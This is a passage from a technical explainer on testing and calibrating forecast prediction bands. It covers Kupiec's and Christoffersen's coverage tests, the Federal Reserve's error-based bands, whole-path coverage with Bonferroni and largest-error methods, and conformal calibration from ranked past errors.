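√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a 90% band and 100 outcomes, the standard error of measured coverage is √(0.09/100), or 3 percentage points. Measured coverage is usually within two standard errors of true coverage, so anything from 84% to 96% would be unsurprising. For a 68% band and 20 outcomes, the standard error is about 10 points, and the two-standard-error range is 47% to 89%.

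With 100 independent outcomes, the measured coverage of a 90% band has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Cutting that to 1 point takes 900 outcomes, or 75 years of monthly forecasts. Large shortfalls take far fewer outcomes to detect. Gardner measured 73% coverage for nominal 90% bands, which would be more than five standard errors too low with 100 outcomes.

### Outcomes that overlap or persist

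Real outcomes are rarely independent. Consecutive year-ahead forecasts made every month share most of their shocks, so one miss is likely to be followed by another. If the company's sales follow a random walk with normal shocks, 100 such outcomes measure the coverage of a 90% band about as precisely as 17 independent ones, and the standard error is about 7 percentage points instead of 3.

Errors also persist when forecasters are slow to change their minds. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Examining the Performance of FOMC Inflation Forecasts* (2024), Federal Reserve policymakers typically start with an inflation forecast near 2% for a given year and revise it as data arrive. They kept revising down before the pandemic and up from 2021. In both periods, the revisions already made helped predict the remaining error. Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Why the Fed’s Published Inflation Forecasts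 Are Meaningless*, point out that the median projections two and three years ahead are almost always 2%, the Fed's target. The error in a forecast that stays at 2% is inflation minus 2%, so it lasts as long as inflation stays high or low.

A rough correction for dependence between successive outcomes uses ρ, the chance of a miss after a miss minus the chance of a miss after a hit. With this correction, n outcomes are worth about n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. For example, a band that misses 55% of the time after a miss and 5% of the time after a hit has 90% coverage overall. Here ρ is 0.5, so 100 outcomes are worth about 33 independent ones, and the standard error of the measured coverage is about 5.2 percentage points.

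Adding more series doesn't necessarily help. If hits and misses have a correlation of c between any two series, N series on one date are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)c) independent outcomes. If c were only 0.02, the 2,482 counties in the population study would be equivalent to about 49 independent outcomes.

### Kupiec's test

Banks face the same problem with value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that they should exceed on only, say, 1% of days. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test that compares the number of misses with the promised number. Ziggel, Berens and colleagues describe it as one of the first formal tests of value-at-risk, and it works for forecast bands too:

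1. Count the misses, x, among n outcomes.
2. Calculate the probability of that record if every outcome had the promised chance, q, of a miss. This is q^x × (1 − q)^(n − x).
3. Calculate it again using the observed miss rate, x/n, in place of q. No other rate makes the record more probable.
4. Take twice the natural logarithm of the second probability divided by the first.
5. Reject the band if the result is above 3.84. For a calibrated band and a reasonably large n, that happens about 5% of the time, because the statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

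With a 90% band and 16 misses in 100, the statistic is

2 × [16 ln(0.16/0.10) + 84 ln(0.84/0.90)] = 2 × (7.52 − 5.80) = 3.45

so the test does not reject the band. With 17 misses it is 2 × (9.02 − 6.72) = 4.60, and the test rejects it. The test also rejects bands with too few misses, and here the cut-off is 4.

| Nominal coverage | Outcomes | Expected misses | Misses that pass | Measured coverage that passes |
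|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 20 | 6.4 | 3 to 10 | 50% to 85% |
| 90% | 20 | 2 | 1 to 5 | 75% to 95% |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 5 to 16 | 84% to 95% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 100 | 82 to 119 | 88.1% to 91.8% |
| 99% | 100 | 1 | 0 to 3 | 97% to 100% |

Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a band is calibrated. If errors are normal and the forecaster's σ is 20% too small, the test needs roughly 120 to 170 independent outcomes, depending on the nominal level, to have an 80% chance of rejecting the band. Collecting that many outcomes from annual forecasts would take more than a century.

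Bands with very high nominal coverage are especially hard to check. With fat-tailed or skewed errors, a 99% band from the normal table may cover only 97% of outcomes, and in 100 outcomes the test would detect this only about one time in three. Showing that such a band is too wide is even harder. For a record with no misses, MathWorks, a software company, gives the statistic as −2n ln(1 − q), where q is the nominal miss rate. The statistic passes 3.84, the 5% critical value, only after 192 outcomes for a 99% band, compared with 19 for a 90% band.

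Counting hits and misses also throws away the size of each error. Berkowitz argued that existing tests of interval forecasts did not suit the sample sizes forecasters usually have, and proposed testing the whole forecast distribution instead. If errors are normal, you can detect a wrong σ about as well with 64 errors measured in units of σ as with 100 hits and misses from a 90% band. For a 99% band, 28 errors match 100 hits and misses. But the forecaster has to assume a shape for the distribution, and the test may reject a band because that shape is wrong in a region that doesn't affect the band's coverage.

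### The Federal Reserve's bands

In *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, Reifschneider and Tulip set out how the Fed builds its bands of one RMSE either side of the median projection:

1. Collect the past 20 years of forecasts from up to six sources: the policymakers, the Fed's staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the US administration and two surveys of private forecasters.
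2. Group the forecasts by the quarter in which each source made them and by how far ahead they look.
3. Calculate each source's RMSE within each group.
4. Average the RMSEs across sources, leaving out near-term forecasts that measure something slightly different, such as annual averages instead of fourth-quarter levels.

For 1996 to 2015, second-quarter forecasts of the next year's consumer price inflation had RMSEs of 1.12 percentage points for the Fed's staff, 0.99 for the administration, and 1.02 and 1.01 for the two surveys. The band extends their average, 1.04 points, on each side of the median. The average excludes the policymakers' own inflation forecasts because they have changed the price index they forecast several times.

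If errors are normal and unbiased, a band of one root mean squared error (RMSE) on either side of the forecast covers 68% of outcomes. Reifschneider and Tulip round this to 70% because the estimates are too imprecise to justify the extra digit. Using ranked errors, as Williams and Goodman did, would avoid the normal assumption. With 20 errors, the 70% band would run from the 4th-ranked error to the 17th. The Reserve Bank of Australia does something similar. Reifschneider and Tulip prefer RMSEs, partly because they are more familiar and partly because they vary less between samples.

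To check the 70% label, they counted how many errors from 1996 to 2015 were within one RMSE, for four variables at 14 horizons each. The shares ranged from 55% to 85%. Kupiec's test would be wrong here, since the errors are correlated over time and across forecasters, so they used a simulation:

1. At each horizon, estimate how strongly each forecaster's errors depend on its own earlier errors, and how closely the new shocks are correlated across forecasters.
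2. Generate 100 years of errors with that pattern, using normal shocks and no bias, and keep the last 20 years.
3. Count the share of errors within the band.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and see how often the share is at least as far from 68% as the real one.

Only two of the 56 real shares were far enough from 68% to have a probability below 5%, and chance alone would produce about three. The two were 84% for same-year inflation forecasts made in the fourth quarter and 83% for interest rate forecasts four quarters ahead. For unemployment forecasts ten quarters ahead, the share was 85%, but the simulation gave a gap that large a 17% probability.

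Reifschneider and Tulip warn that Kupiec's test probably has little power. Even with 20 independent outcomes, it would reject a band with a true coverage of 55% only about one time in four. The simulation also can't show whether past RMSEs predict future errors, because the RMSEs come from the same 20 years as the errors. It mainly tests whether the errors have roughly the shape of a normal distribution.

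Reifschneider and Tulip also looked at the policymakers' own forecasts since late 2007. Across all horizons, 72% of errors for growth, 78% for unemployment and 75% for inflation fell within one RMSE. These shares are close to 70%, but the forecasts overlap heavily and cover only about eight years of outcomes. Eight independent outcomes would give a standard error of 16 percentage points. The RMSEs also appear to be those for 1996–2015, which include the financial crisis, so the bands available to a reader in 2007 would have been narrower for growth and unemployment.

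### Different windows, different bands

The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gives RMSEs for 2006 to 2025. The table compares them with those from the earlier window, in percentage points, for forecasts made around midyear.

| | Same year, 1996–2015 | Same year, 2006–2025 | Next year, 1996–2015 | Next year, 2006–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 1.40 | 1.7 | 2.06 | 1.8 |
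| Unemployment rate | 0.39 | 0.9 | 1.26 | 1.4 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.04 | 1.6 |
| Short-term interest rates | 0.72 | 0.7 | 1.95 | 1.8 |

The band for next year's inflation is now about 54% wider, though the old and new bands are both labeled 70%. Assuming normal errors, the old band would cover only 48% of outcomes if the typical error is really 1.6 points, and the new band will cover 88% if errors shrink back to 1.04. One more miss of about 5.4 points in 20 years could explain the whole increase in width.

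Changes on this scale have happened before, as when the Fed staff's errors in forecasting growth shrank by roughly 40% after 1984. Unlike the Fed, the European Central Bank discards errors larger than two standard deviations, which keeps rare events from dominating the bands. If errors are normally distributed, however, this rule lowers the standard deviation by about 12% and would cut the coverage of a band at k = 1 from 68% to 62%.

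### Coverage since 2020

Reifschneider and Tulip's count ends in 2015, but the next table gives a small check of later years. It compares the median policymaker's September 2020 projections of growth for 2020 through 2023 (Federal Reserve, *Table data for charts presented with Summary of Economic Projections*, 2020) with the growth figures that the Federal Reserve (2024) later published. The table uses RMSEs from 1996–2015 as a stand-in for the slightly later window that the Fed would have used.

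| Year | Projected growth | RMSE | Actual growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −3.7% | 1.26 | −1.1% | Miss |
| 2021 | 4.0% | 1.96 | 5.4% | Hit |
| 2022 | 3.0% | 2.05 | 0.7% | Miss |
| 2023 | 2.5% | 2.10 | 3.1% | Hit |

Two of the four outcomes fall inside the band, so coverage is 50%. Statisticians later revised growth for 2022 from 0.7% to 1.3%, which moves that outcome inside the band and raises coverage to 75%. Measured coverage can therefore depend on when the forecaster looks up the outcomes.

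The inflation forecasts did much worse. In December 2020, the median projections for inflation excluding food and energy were 1.8% for 2021 and 1.9% for 2022, according to the Chicago Fed. Inflation on that measure was close to 5% in both years, so both projections were about 3 points too low, roughly three times the typical past error for consumer prices. By June 2021, the median projection for 2022 was still only 2.1% (Federal Reserve, 2021). But one surge in prices caused the misses in both years, so they count as little more than one piece of evidence about how often the bands fail.

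The record may also stop growing. In June 2026 the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, declined to submit an interest rate projection and began a review of the bank's communications (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*). Hoffman (2026), in *The Fed’s forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them*, argues that Warsh is probably right to think the published projections are more trouble than they're worth. The Fed was still releasing its projections in September.

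### When average coverage hides failure

A band can have the right average coverage over a long record and still be a bad band. For example, the company whose months are half calm and half turbulent might now have σ = 1 in calm months and σ = 3 in turbulent ones, with a forecaster who uses one band for both. The overall standard deviation is √((1 + 9)/2), or 2.24, so a band at k = 1.645 reaches 3.68 units either side of the forecast. If errors are normal within each kind of month, coverage is as follows.

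| | Band's reach in units of the true σ | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Calm months | 3.68 | 99.98% |
| Turbulent months | 1.23 | 78% |
| All months | | 89% |

In 100 months, the band should produce about 11 misses, and Kupiec's test will reject it about as rarely as it would a calibrated one. Nearly all of the misses come in turbulent months, when the miss rate is more than double the nominal 10%. A band that used the right σ in each kind of month would cover 90% of outcomes in both and be about a tenth narrower on average.

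The Chicago Fed found that the Fed's inflation projections for the next year were off by about a quarter of a point on average from 2011 to 2019. A band of about ±1 point would have contained nearly all of those outcomes but would have missed both 2021 and 2022 by a wide margin. Averaging the two periods would make the band look much better calibrated than it was in either.

### Christoffersen's test for clustered misses

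Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, criticised earlier work for testing only average coverage and for implicitly assuming that the typical size of errors never changes. If a one-step band is right given everything known at the time, its misses should be unpredictable. For example, a 90% band should miss 10% of the time whether or not the previous band missed. To test this, he treats the sequence of hits and misses as a Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss may depend on the previous outcome.

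Suppose a 90% band has 11 misses in 100 months. Kupiec's statistic is only 0.1, so the number of misses is fine. But suppose five of the misses came straight after another miss, and the record began and ended with a hit. There are 99 pairs of consecutive months:

| | Next month a hit | Next month a miss | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a hit | 82 | 6 | 6.8% |
| After a miss | 6 | 5 | 45.5% |

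The miss rates are ratios of the counts (Danielsson 2017, *Testing the independence of violations, Section 8.3.2 p. 155-6*). Like Kupiec's test, this one compares two probabilities for the record, one using the two separate miss rates and the other using a single rate of 11 in 99. The record is about 150 times as probable with separate rates, which gives a statistic of 10.1, well above the threshold of 3.84. Adding Kupiec's statistic gives a combined test of the number of misses and their timing. The total is 10.2, and the threshold is 5.99 because the combined test covers two conditions.

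In the calm-and-turbulent case, the misses are strongly clustered, but 78% of turbulent months are still inside the band, so only two or three of the 11 misses would typically follow another miss. With 100 months of data, Christoffersen's test would detect the clustering only about one time in five, and it would need 500 months or more to have an 80% chance. The test also compares each outcome only with the one before it, so it can fail to detect a pattern in which misses come every few months. *Backtesting Value‐at‐Risk* extends it to longer patterns.

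Splitting the record is much more powerful if the forecaster can tell fairly well which months are turbulent. Kupiec's statistic is 6.2 for 50 turbulent months with 11 misses and 10.5 for 50 calm months with no misses, so the test rejects the band in both groups. The forecaster has to sort the months by something known when making the forecast, such as the size of recent errors. Sorting them by how large the errors turned out to be would put most of the misses in the turbulent group even if the band were perfect.

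Fed policymakers' own assessments of uncertainty could be used to divide the outcomes into two periods. From late 2007 to early 2013, a large majority considered uncertainty about growth and unemployment higher than usual. From mid-2013, a large majority considered it broadly normal. Comparing coverage in the two periods would be a sensible test, though each contains only a few independent years.

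Christoffersen's test is also misleading when applied directly to overlapping forecasts, because they produce runs of misses even when the band is right. The forecaster can test only every twelfth forecast, which leaves few outcomes, or build the overlap into a simulation, as Reifschneider and Tulip did.

Clark, McCracken and Mertens (2020), in *Modeling Time-Varying Uncertainty of Multiple-Horizon Forecast Errors*, used the overlap instead. They split each long-horizon error into the successive updates that forecasters made as the date approached, then let the typical size of those updates change over time. For a survey of professional forecasters, this method measured uncertainty more accurately than simple variances of past errors. It works best when nobody can predict the updates, which was not true of the Fed policymakers' inflation forecasts. A forecaster can also widen the band after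 misses.

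## Does a band that covers each date also cover the whole path?

A band that covers each date usually does not cover the whole path. The figures so far measure pointwise coverage, which counts outcomes one date at a time. Path coverage, the chance that the outcomes on all dates fall inside the band, is nearly always lower.

Suppose the company forecasts sales for each of the next twelve months, with a 95% band for each month. If the monthly errors are independent, the chance that all twelve outcomes land inside is

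0.95¹² = 0.54

so nearly half of all years will contain at least one miss. With 80% bands, only 7% of years would be free of misses. The bands are still calibrated, because a 95% band should miss 5% of the time, or 0.6 times in twelve months.

### Errors that move together

Errors at neighbouring dates are usually positively correlated, which raises path coverage. In a random walk, for example, if sales are 10 units above the forecast in March, April's error is that 10 plus one new step. A path near the centre therefore tends to stay inside the band, while one that has left tends to stay outside for a while. With normal steps and σ_h growing with √h, about 79% of twelve-month paths stay inside the 95% band throughout.

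Paths average 0.6 misses in both cases, but with the random walk the misses fall in fewer paths. With independent errors, 46% of paths have at least one miss, and those paths average 1.3 misses each. With the random walk, 21% of paths have at least one, and those paths average nearly three.

For series that drift back towards their average, coverage of the whole path falls in between. In *Empirical Simultaneous Prediction Regions for Path-Forecasts* (2012), Jordà, Knüppel and Marcellino simulated series in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a normally distributed shock. The 95% bands contained 60% of twelve-date paths when the fraction was 0.5, and 74% when it was 0.9.

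With 95% bands on twelve dates, path coverage is between 40% and 95%, according to a general formula in Wolf and Wunderli's *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions* (2015). It would be 40% if no path ever missed more than one band, and 95% if every path that missed one band missed them all. The bands alone can't show where in this range a forecast's path coverage falls. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves that two forecasts can match in distribution on every date and still give different probabilities for events that depend on the whole path.

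### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest way to get path coverage is to divide the allowed miss rate equally among the dates. The chance of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the chances of a miss on each date. To keep the chance of any miss at or below 5% over twelve dates, the forecaster allows each date a miss rate of 0.05/12, or 0.42%. With normal errors, that raises the multiplier k from 1.96 to 2.87 and makes the band 46% wider.

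This works however the errors are correlated, but the band is usually wider than necessary. The sum counts a path once for every date it falls outside the band, so when paths stay outside for several dates in a row, it overstates how many paths leave the band. The table shows the effect for twelve dates and normal errors.

| Errors | Path coverage at k = 1.96 | k needed for 95% path coverage | Path coverage at k = 2.87 |
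|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 54% | 2.86 | 95% |
| Random walk | 79% | 2.59 | 98% |
| Same number of σ_h on every date | 95% | 1.96 | 99.6% |

The correction is almost exact for independent errors, but it makes the band about 11% too wide for the random walk. *Model-free Bootstrap Prediction Regions for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) likewise describes the correction as especially conservative when errors at different horizons are correlated.

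The Bonferroni band can also cover too few paths. Its miss rate of 0.42% per date lies far out in the tail, where the normal table is least reliable. When Jordà and colleagues drew shocks from a fat-tailed t distribution and set the fraction at 0.5, the band covered 87% of twelve-date paths instead of 95%. At 0.9 it covered 94%, probably because errors at long horizons then combine many shocks and are closer to normal.

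A forecaster can avoid the normal table by ranking past errors, but the correction then needs a long record. A 95% band for twelve dates allows a miss rate of 0.42%, or 1 in 240, at each date, so it needs at least 239 past errors at each horizon. Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, met this need by pooling errors across a collection of more than 3,000 monthly sales series. The resulting band met its 90% target for whole twelve-month paths. It scored worse than the best methods aimed at single dates, but the score penalized width and misses date by date, so a band built for whole paths was bound to do badly.

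### Using the largest error on each path

A path stays inside a band exactly when its largest error, measured in units of σ_h, is no bigger than k. The forecaster can therefore find k directly:

1. Collect many paths of forecast errors, either simulated or from past forecasts.
2. Divide each error by σ_h for its horizon.
3. Record the largest ratio on each path, ignoring signs.
4. Set k so that the target share of paths have a largest ratio of k or less.

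Suppose the company has ten past three-month forecasts and wants 80% path coverage.

| Path | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −1.2 | −0.9 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 7 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 8 | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.1 | 2.1 |
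| 9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

At k = 1.28, the usual multiplier for 80% coverage, the band contains eight of the ten outcomes in every month but only seven whole paths. The eighth-smallest number in the last column is 1.6, so the band at k = 1.6 contains eight whole paths. The Bonferroni correction gives k = 1.83, a wider band that contains nine. If σ_h is 4, 5.7 and 6.9 units, the band at k = 1.6 extends 6.4, 9.1 and 11.1 units either side of the forecast.

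The method needs no assumption about correlation because the paths already contain it. Ten paths are far too few in practice. Wolf and Wunderli recommend simulating at least 1,000 and refitting the model each time, as Pascual and colleagues do.

Dividing by σ_h in step 2 spreads the risk of a miss roughly evenly across dates. Path coverage alone doesn't guarantee a sensible band. Wolf and Wunderli point out that a band with 95% coverage on the first date and infinite width on every later date has 95% path coverage.

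They tested their method on simulated data from a model of US unemployment, with 100 observations per history. The forecaster used a simpler type of model, so the forecasts were slightly wrong, as they would be in practice. All the bands had a 90% target. The last two columns are for a version that allows up to two misses per path.

| Dates | Single-date bands: path coverage | Width | Whole-path band: coverage | Width | Up to two misses: coverage | Width |
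|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64% | 1.5 | 89% | 2.3 | 90% | 1.4 |
| 12 | 45% | 1.6 | 89% | 2.7 | 90% | 1.9 |
| 24 | 24% | 1.6 | 89% | 3.1 | 91% | 2.4 |

A band that covers all 24 dates must be nearly twice as wide as the single-date band. Allowing two misses removes almost half of the extra width. The simulations did not include a Bonferroni band, so they don't show how much narrower the largest-error band is.

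Simulated paths repeat any mistakes in the model, so Perez-Diaz and colleagues advise checking path coverage on held-out data and suggest adjusting the width using the largest errors on past forecast paths. *The Simulacrum* (2026) applies the same idea when training a neural network, penalising the band for its worst horizon instead of the average across horizons.

### Regions built from the Federal Reserve's recorded errors

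Jordà and colleagues wanted path bands for forecasts whose model is secret. Their example is the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of growth and inflation for the current quarter and the next four. They ran a rolling-origin test on 75 paths from 1985 to 2003, estimating σ_h and the correlations between horizons from the latest 40 error paths at each origin.

Their bands are not designed to contain every outcome on a path. They aim to catch "stray trajectories as opposed to stray observations", because a central bank probably cares more about the overall course of inflation than about one odd quarter. The method works as follows:

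1. Split each error path into uncorrelated pieces: the first quarter's error, then the part of the second quarter's error that the first doesn't predict, and so on.
2. Measure each piece in units of its own standard deviation and add up the squares. With normal errors, the total for h quarters follows a chi-square distribution with h degrees of freedom, which gives a cut-off.
3. Divide that cut-off equally among the h pieces to get an allowance for each quarter, then recombine the allowances into a band.

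For a 95% band, the allowances for the five quarters are 1.96, 1.73, 1.61, 1.54 and 1.49. If errors were independent, these would be the multipliers, and the band would contain only about 59% of five-quarter paths, compared with 77% for ordinary single-date bands. If errors followed a random walk, the allowances would add up, and the band would reach 3.7σ_h in the fifth quarter. The band's path coverage therefore depends heavily on how correlated the errors are.

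| Forecast | Target | Single-date bands | Bonferroni | Jordà and colleagues' bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 68% | 31% | 79% | 60% |
| Inflation | 95% | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Growth | 68% | 27% | 72% | 51% |
| Growth | 95% | 73% | 100% | 91% |

The table shows the share of paths that stayed inside the bands on all five dates. The single-date bands did badly, especially at 68%. Jordà and colleagues' bands were slightly closer to the target than Bonferroni in three cases and much further away in the fourth. But the test paths overlap, so 75 of them are equivalent to only about 16 independent ones, and the standard error at 68% is about 12 percentage points. The staff's growth forecast errors also shrank after 1984, so bands based on errors from the 1970s were probably too wide in the early years of the test.

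Beyond the first quarter, the single-date bands were the narrowest. The Bonferroni bands were generally wider than those of Jordà and colleagues at short horizons and sometimes narrower at longer ones. With normal errors, the Bonferroni correction for five dates raises the multiplier k from 1.96 to 2.58 at the 95% level, and from 1 to 1.85 at the 68% level.

Wolf and Wunderli tested the same kind of band with a 90% target and found that, in some simulations with 24 dates, it covered the whole path less than 50% of the time. They conclude that forecasters shouldn't use it. Their conclusion seems right for anyone who needs every date covered, although Jordà and colleagues designed the band for a different purpose.

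### Covering all horizons at once with conformal methods

Conformal methods, which size a band from a ranked list of past errors, can also treat a whole path as one outcome. In *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, He and Yang (2026) score each past path by dividing the squared error at each horizon by the recent average squared error at that horizon, then averaging the results. They take the 90th percentile of these scores as a cut-off, giving more weight to past forecasts made in similar conditions. The prediction region contains every future path with a score below the cut-off.

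They compared this with a Bonferroni version of a conformal method on hourly output from a Texas wind farm and hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. For H dates, the size of a region is the H-th root of its volume, which is comparable to a band's average width.

| Data | Hours ahead | He and Yang: path coverage | Size | Bonferroni: path coverage | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 3 | 90.0% | 127 | 96.5% | 152 |
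| Wind | 10 | 90.4% | 205 | 97.8% | 235 |
| Bicycles | 3 | 90.2% | 2.35 | 92.3% | 2.65 |
| Bicycles | 10 | 89.5% | 3.93 | 90.8% | 3.99 |

On the wind data, He and Yang's coverage is much closer to the 90% target than Bonferroni's, which missed only 2.2% of ten-hour paths. The size advantage is harder to interpret because Bonferroni produces a box, which a forecaster can draw as a band, while He and Yang's region is an ellipsoid. The error an ellipsoid allows in hour 3 depends on the errors in the other hours.

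An ellipsoid has less volume than a box with the same path coverage. For ten independent normal errors and exactly 90% path coverage, it is about 14% smaller by this measure, similar to the 13% difference for wind at ten hours. But a band that contains the whole ellipsoid would need k = 4.0, compared with 2.56 for the box. He and Yang's method is therefore useful for checking whether a complete scenario is plausible, but much less useful for drawing a band.

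### Who needs path coverage?

Perez-Diaz and colleagues give the example of dam managers who schedule a week of water releases and need a band that contains the outcome on all seven days. Engineers who plan maintenance on a computer system need a band that contains its load throughout the next 24 hours. A manufacturer with an alarm on a furnace needs only single-date coverage, because it decides what to do minute by minute.

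A reserve that must never run out needs path coverage, but only on one side. Suppose the company tops up its spare stock every month, and its monthly sales errors are independent with σ = 4. A reserve of 6.6 units is enough in 95% of months, but the company needs 10.5 units to have a 95% chance of getting through all twelve. Wolf and Wunderli's method has a one-sided version for this, which uses the largest error in the harmful direction.

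If the company can't refill the reserve during the year, the reserve has to cover the running total of the errors at every date. A reserve of 23 units has a 95% chance of covering the total at year-end, but about a 7% chance of running out by then. Raising the reserve to 25 units lowers that 7% to 5%. The increase is small because most paths that exhaust the reserve during the year also end the year with a total above it.

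A company that only wants to forecast the year's total doesn't need path coverage, since there is only one outcome, but it does need the right σ for that total. With independent monthly errors, σ is 4 × √12, or 13.9 units, and the 95% band is ±27 units. Adding up the edges of the twelve monthly bands would give ±94 units, which would be right only if every month's error were the same. The company can measure σ directly from the errors in its past forecasts of annual totals, which avoids estimating the correlations between months.

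## How can the multiplier be set from past errors?

A forecaster who doesn't trust the normal table can set the multiplier from a record of past errors. The multiplier for the whole-path bands came from the largest error on each path. The method is simpler for a single date.

### Searching for k on a validation period

The direct way is to try values of k and see which one works:

1. Fit the forecasting model to the early part of the record.
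2. Forecast the next part, known as the validation period, and divide the size of each error by σ.
3. Try larger and larger values of k, and keep the smallest one whose band contains the target share of validation outcomes.

Suppose the company has 20 validation errors, and the five largest are 1.10, 1.21, 1.38, 1.70 and 2.60 times σ. A 90% band has to contain 18 of the 20 outcomes, so the smallest multiplier that works is k = 1.38. With σ = 4, the band extends about 5.5 units on either side of the forecast.

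The search needs no assumption about the shape of the errors, and it makes up for a σ that is too small. Gardner's 1,001 series needed a multiplier of nearly 3.16 for 90% coverage, almost twice the normal table's 1.645. A search on held-out data would have found roughly that figure without anyone working out what was wrong with σ.

*Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries* applies the method to the number of deaths at each age in 24 countries. The researchers kept the last 20 years of each record for testing and used an earlier validation period to set the bands. At each horizon, each of 111 ages had its own σ, and all ages shared one k, chosen so that about 80% of the validation errors fell inside the band. This k generally grew with the horizon, even though σ was already specific to the horizon. One possible reason is bias, since σ measures the spread of errors around their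 average, while the band has to cover their distance from zero.

On the test years, the gap between actual coverage and the 80% target averaged 7 to 12 percentage points for seven of the eight combinations of sex and model, and 21 points for the eighth. These are absolute gaps, so they don't show whether the bands were too narrow or too wide. The validation period gave very few errors at long horizons, and having 111 ages adds less information than 111 independent errors would, because errors at neighbouring ages in the same year tend to be similar. The test years also include the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in every country except Slovakia.

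The researchers could see this only because they had separate test years. In the sales example, the band with k = 1.38 contains 90% of the validation outcomes because the company searched for a k that gave that result. The same search would have reached 90% with a terrible forecast. To measure coverage, the company needs a third period that it hasn't used to fit the model or choose k. If it then changes k because the result is disappointing, it needs a fourth period to measure coverage again.

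A rolling-origin test wastes less data, because every outcome is a fair test of k before it becomes calibration data.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration replaces the search with a rank. For n past errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, k is the

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest

of the errors, measured in units of σ and ignoring signs. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With the company's 20 errors and a 90% target, 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, so k is the 19th smallest error, 1.70, which is one place further up the list than the search went.

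Suppose the company drops its oldest error, a small one, leaving 19 so that the ranks are whole numbers. For 90% coverage, (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so k is the 18th smallest error, 1.70, and the band reaches 6.8 units either side. For 95%, 20 × 0.95 = 19, so k is the largest error, 2.60, and the band reaches 10.4 units. Multipliers from the normal table would give 6.6 and 7.8 units.

The method has a guarantee if the past errors and the next one are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The proof needs only their ranks:

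1. Add the next error to the 19 past ones, making a list of 20.
2. The next error has a 1 in 20 chance of being the smallest, a 1 in 20 chance of being the second smallest, and so on up to the largest.
3. The outcome falls outside the 90% band only if its error is larger than the 18th smallest past error, which makes it 19th or 20th on the new list.
4. The chance of that is 2 in 20, so coverage is 90%.

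In general, using the r-th smallest of n errors gives coverage of r/(n + 1) if there are no ties, and the formula picks the smallest r whose coverage reaches the target. This holds for any error distribution, even if the forecasting model is bad.

The same argument shows how far the band's true coverage falls below the target. To cover 90% of n validation errors, the search picks the ⌈0.9n⌉-th smallest. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give the true coverage of such a band as ⌈0.9n⌉/(n + 1). That is 82% for 10 errors, 86% for 20, 88% for 50 and 89% for 100.

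The guarantee also requires a minimum number of past errors. Even the largest of n errors guarantees coverage of only n/(n + 1), so a 90% band needs at least 9 past errors, a 95% band needs 19 and a 99% band needs 99. With fewer errors, only an infinitely wide band guarantees the intended coverage.

The 90% coverage is an average over many possible records. If errors are independent, the true coverage of a band set from 19 errors typically differs from 90% by about 6.5 percentage points, because the 18th smallest error varies a lot from one record to another. With 99 errors, the typical difference is about 3 points.

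### When σ matters

If the standard deviation σ is the same for every forecast, it cancels out. The company's 18th smallest error was 6.8 units. Dividing by σ = 4 gives k = 1.70, and multiplying k by σ gives 6.8 units again. If the company had wrongly set σ to 2, k would be 3.40 and the band would be the same.

σ matters only if it differs between the errors on the list, for example because they come from different horizons, products or periods. For the company with calm and turbulent months, ranking the raw errors gives one band for every month, with the uneven coverage described earlier. If the company can tell the months apart, it can divide each error by that month's σ before ranking, which restores the right coverage in both.

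Scaling also lets a forecaster pool short records. A company with 12 errors for each of ten products can't set a 95% band from one product's errors alone, but it can rank all 120 scaled errors together. This works best if the error distributions of different products have roughly the same shape and their forecasts don't tend to miss in the same month.

### Where the guarantee fails

Forecast errors over time are rarely exchangeable. If a turbulent period has just begun, the next error is much more likely to rank near the top of the list than near the bottom, so step 2 of the proof fails. If σ rises from 4 to 6, as in the earlier example, the band of ±6.8 units covers only 74% of normally distributed errors.

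A common response is to rank only recent errors. Halkiewicz (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence*, worked out how many to keep. He assumes that the error distribution drifts gradually and that errors far apart in time are nearly independent. With the latest m errors out of a history of T periods, the coverage error has two parts that depend on m. One is noise from having few errors, which shrinks like 1/√m. The other comes from old errors that no longer resemble current ones, and it grows like m/T. The total is

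A/√m + B × m/T

where A and B depend on the series. It is smallest at m = (A × T/2B)^(2/3), so the best window grows in proportion to T^(2/3). With eight times as much history, the best window is four times as long, and the coverage error is half as large.

Nobody knows A and B in practice. Halkiewicz recommends trying a range of windows on validation data and keeping the one with the best interval score, which is the band's width plus a penalty for misses. The windows he chose this way for one-step-ahead 90% bands were very different from T^(2/3).

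| Series | Periods (T) | T^(2/3) | Chosen window |
|---|---|---|---|
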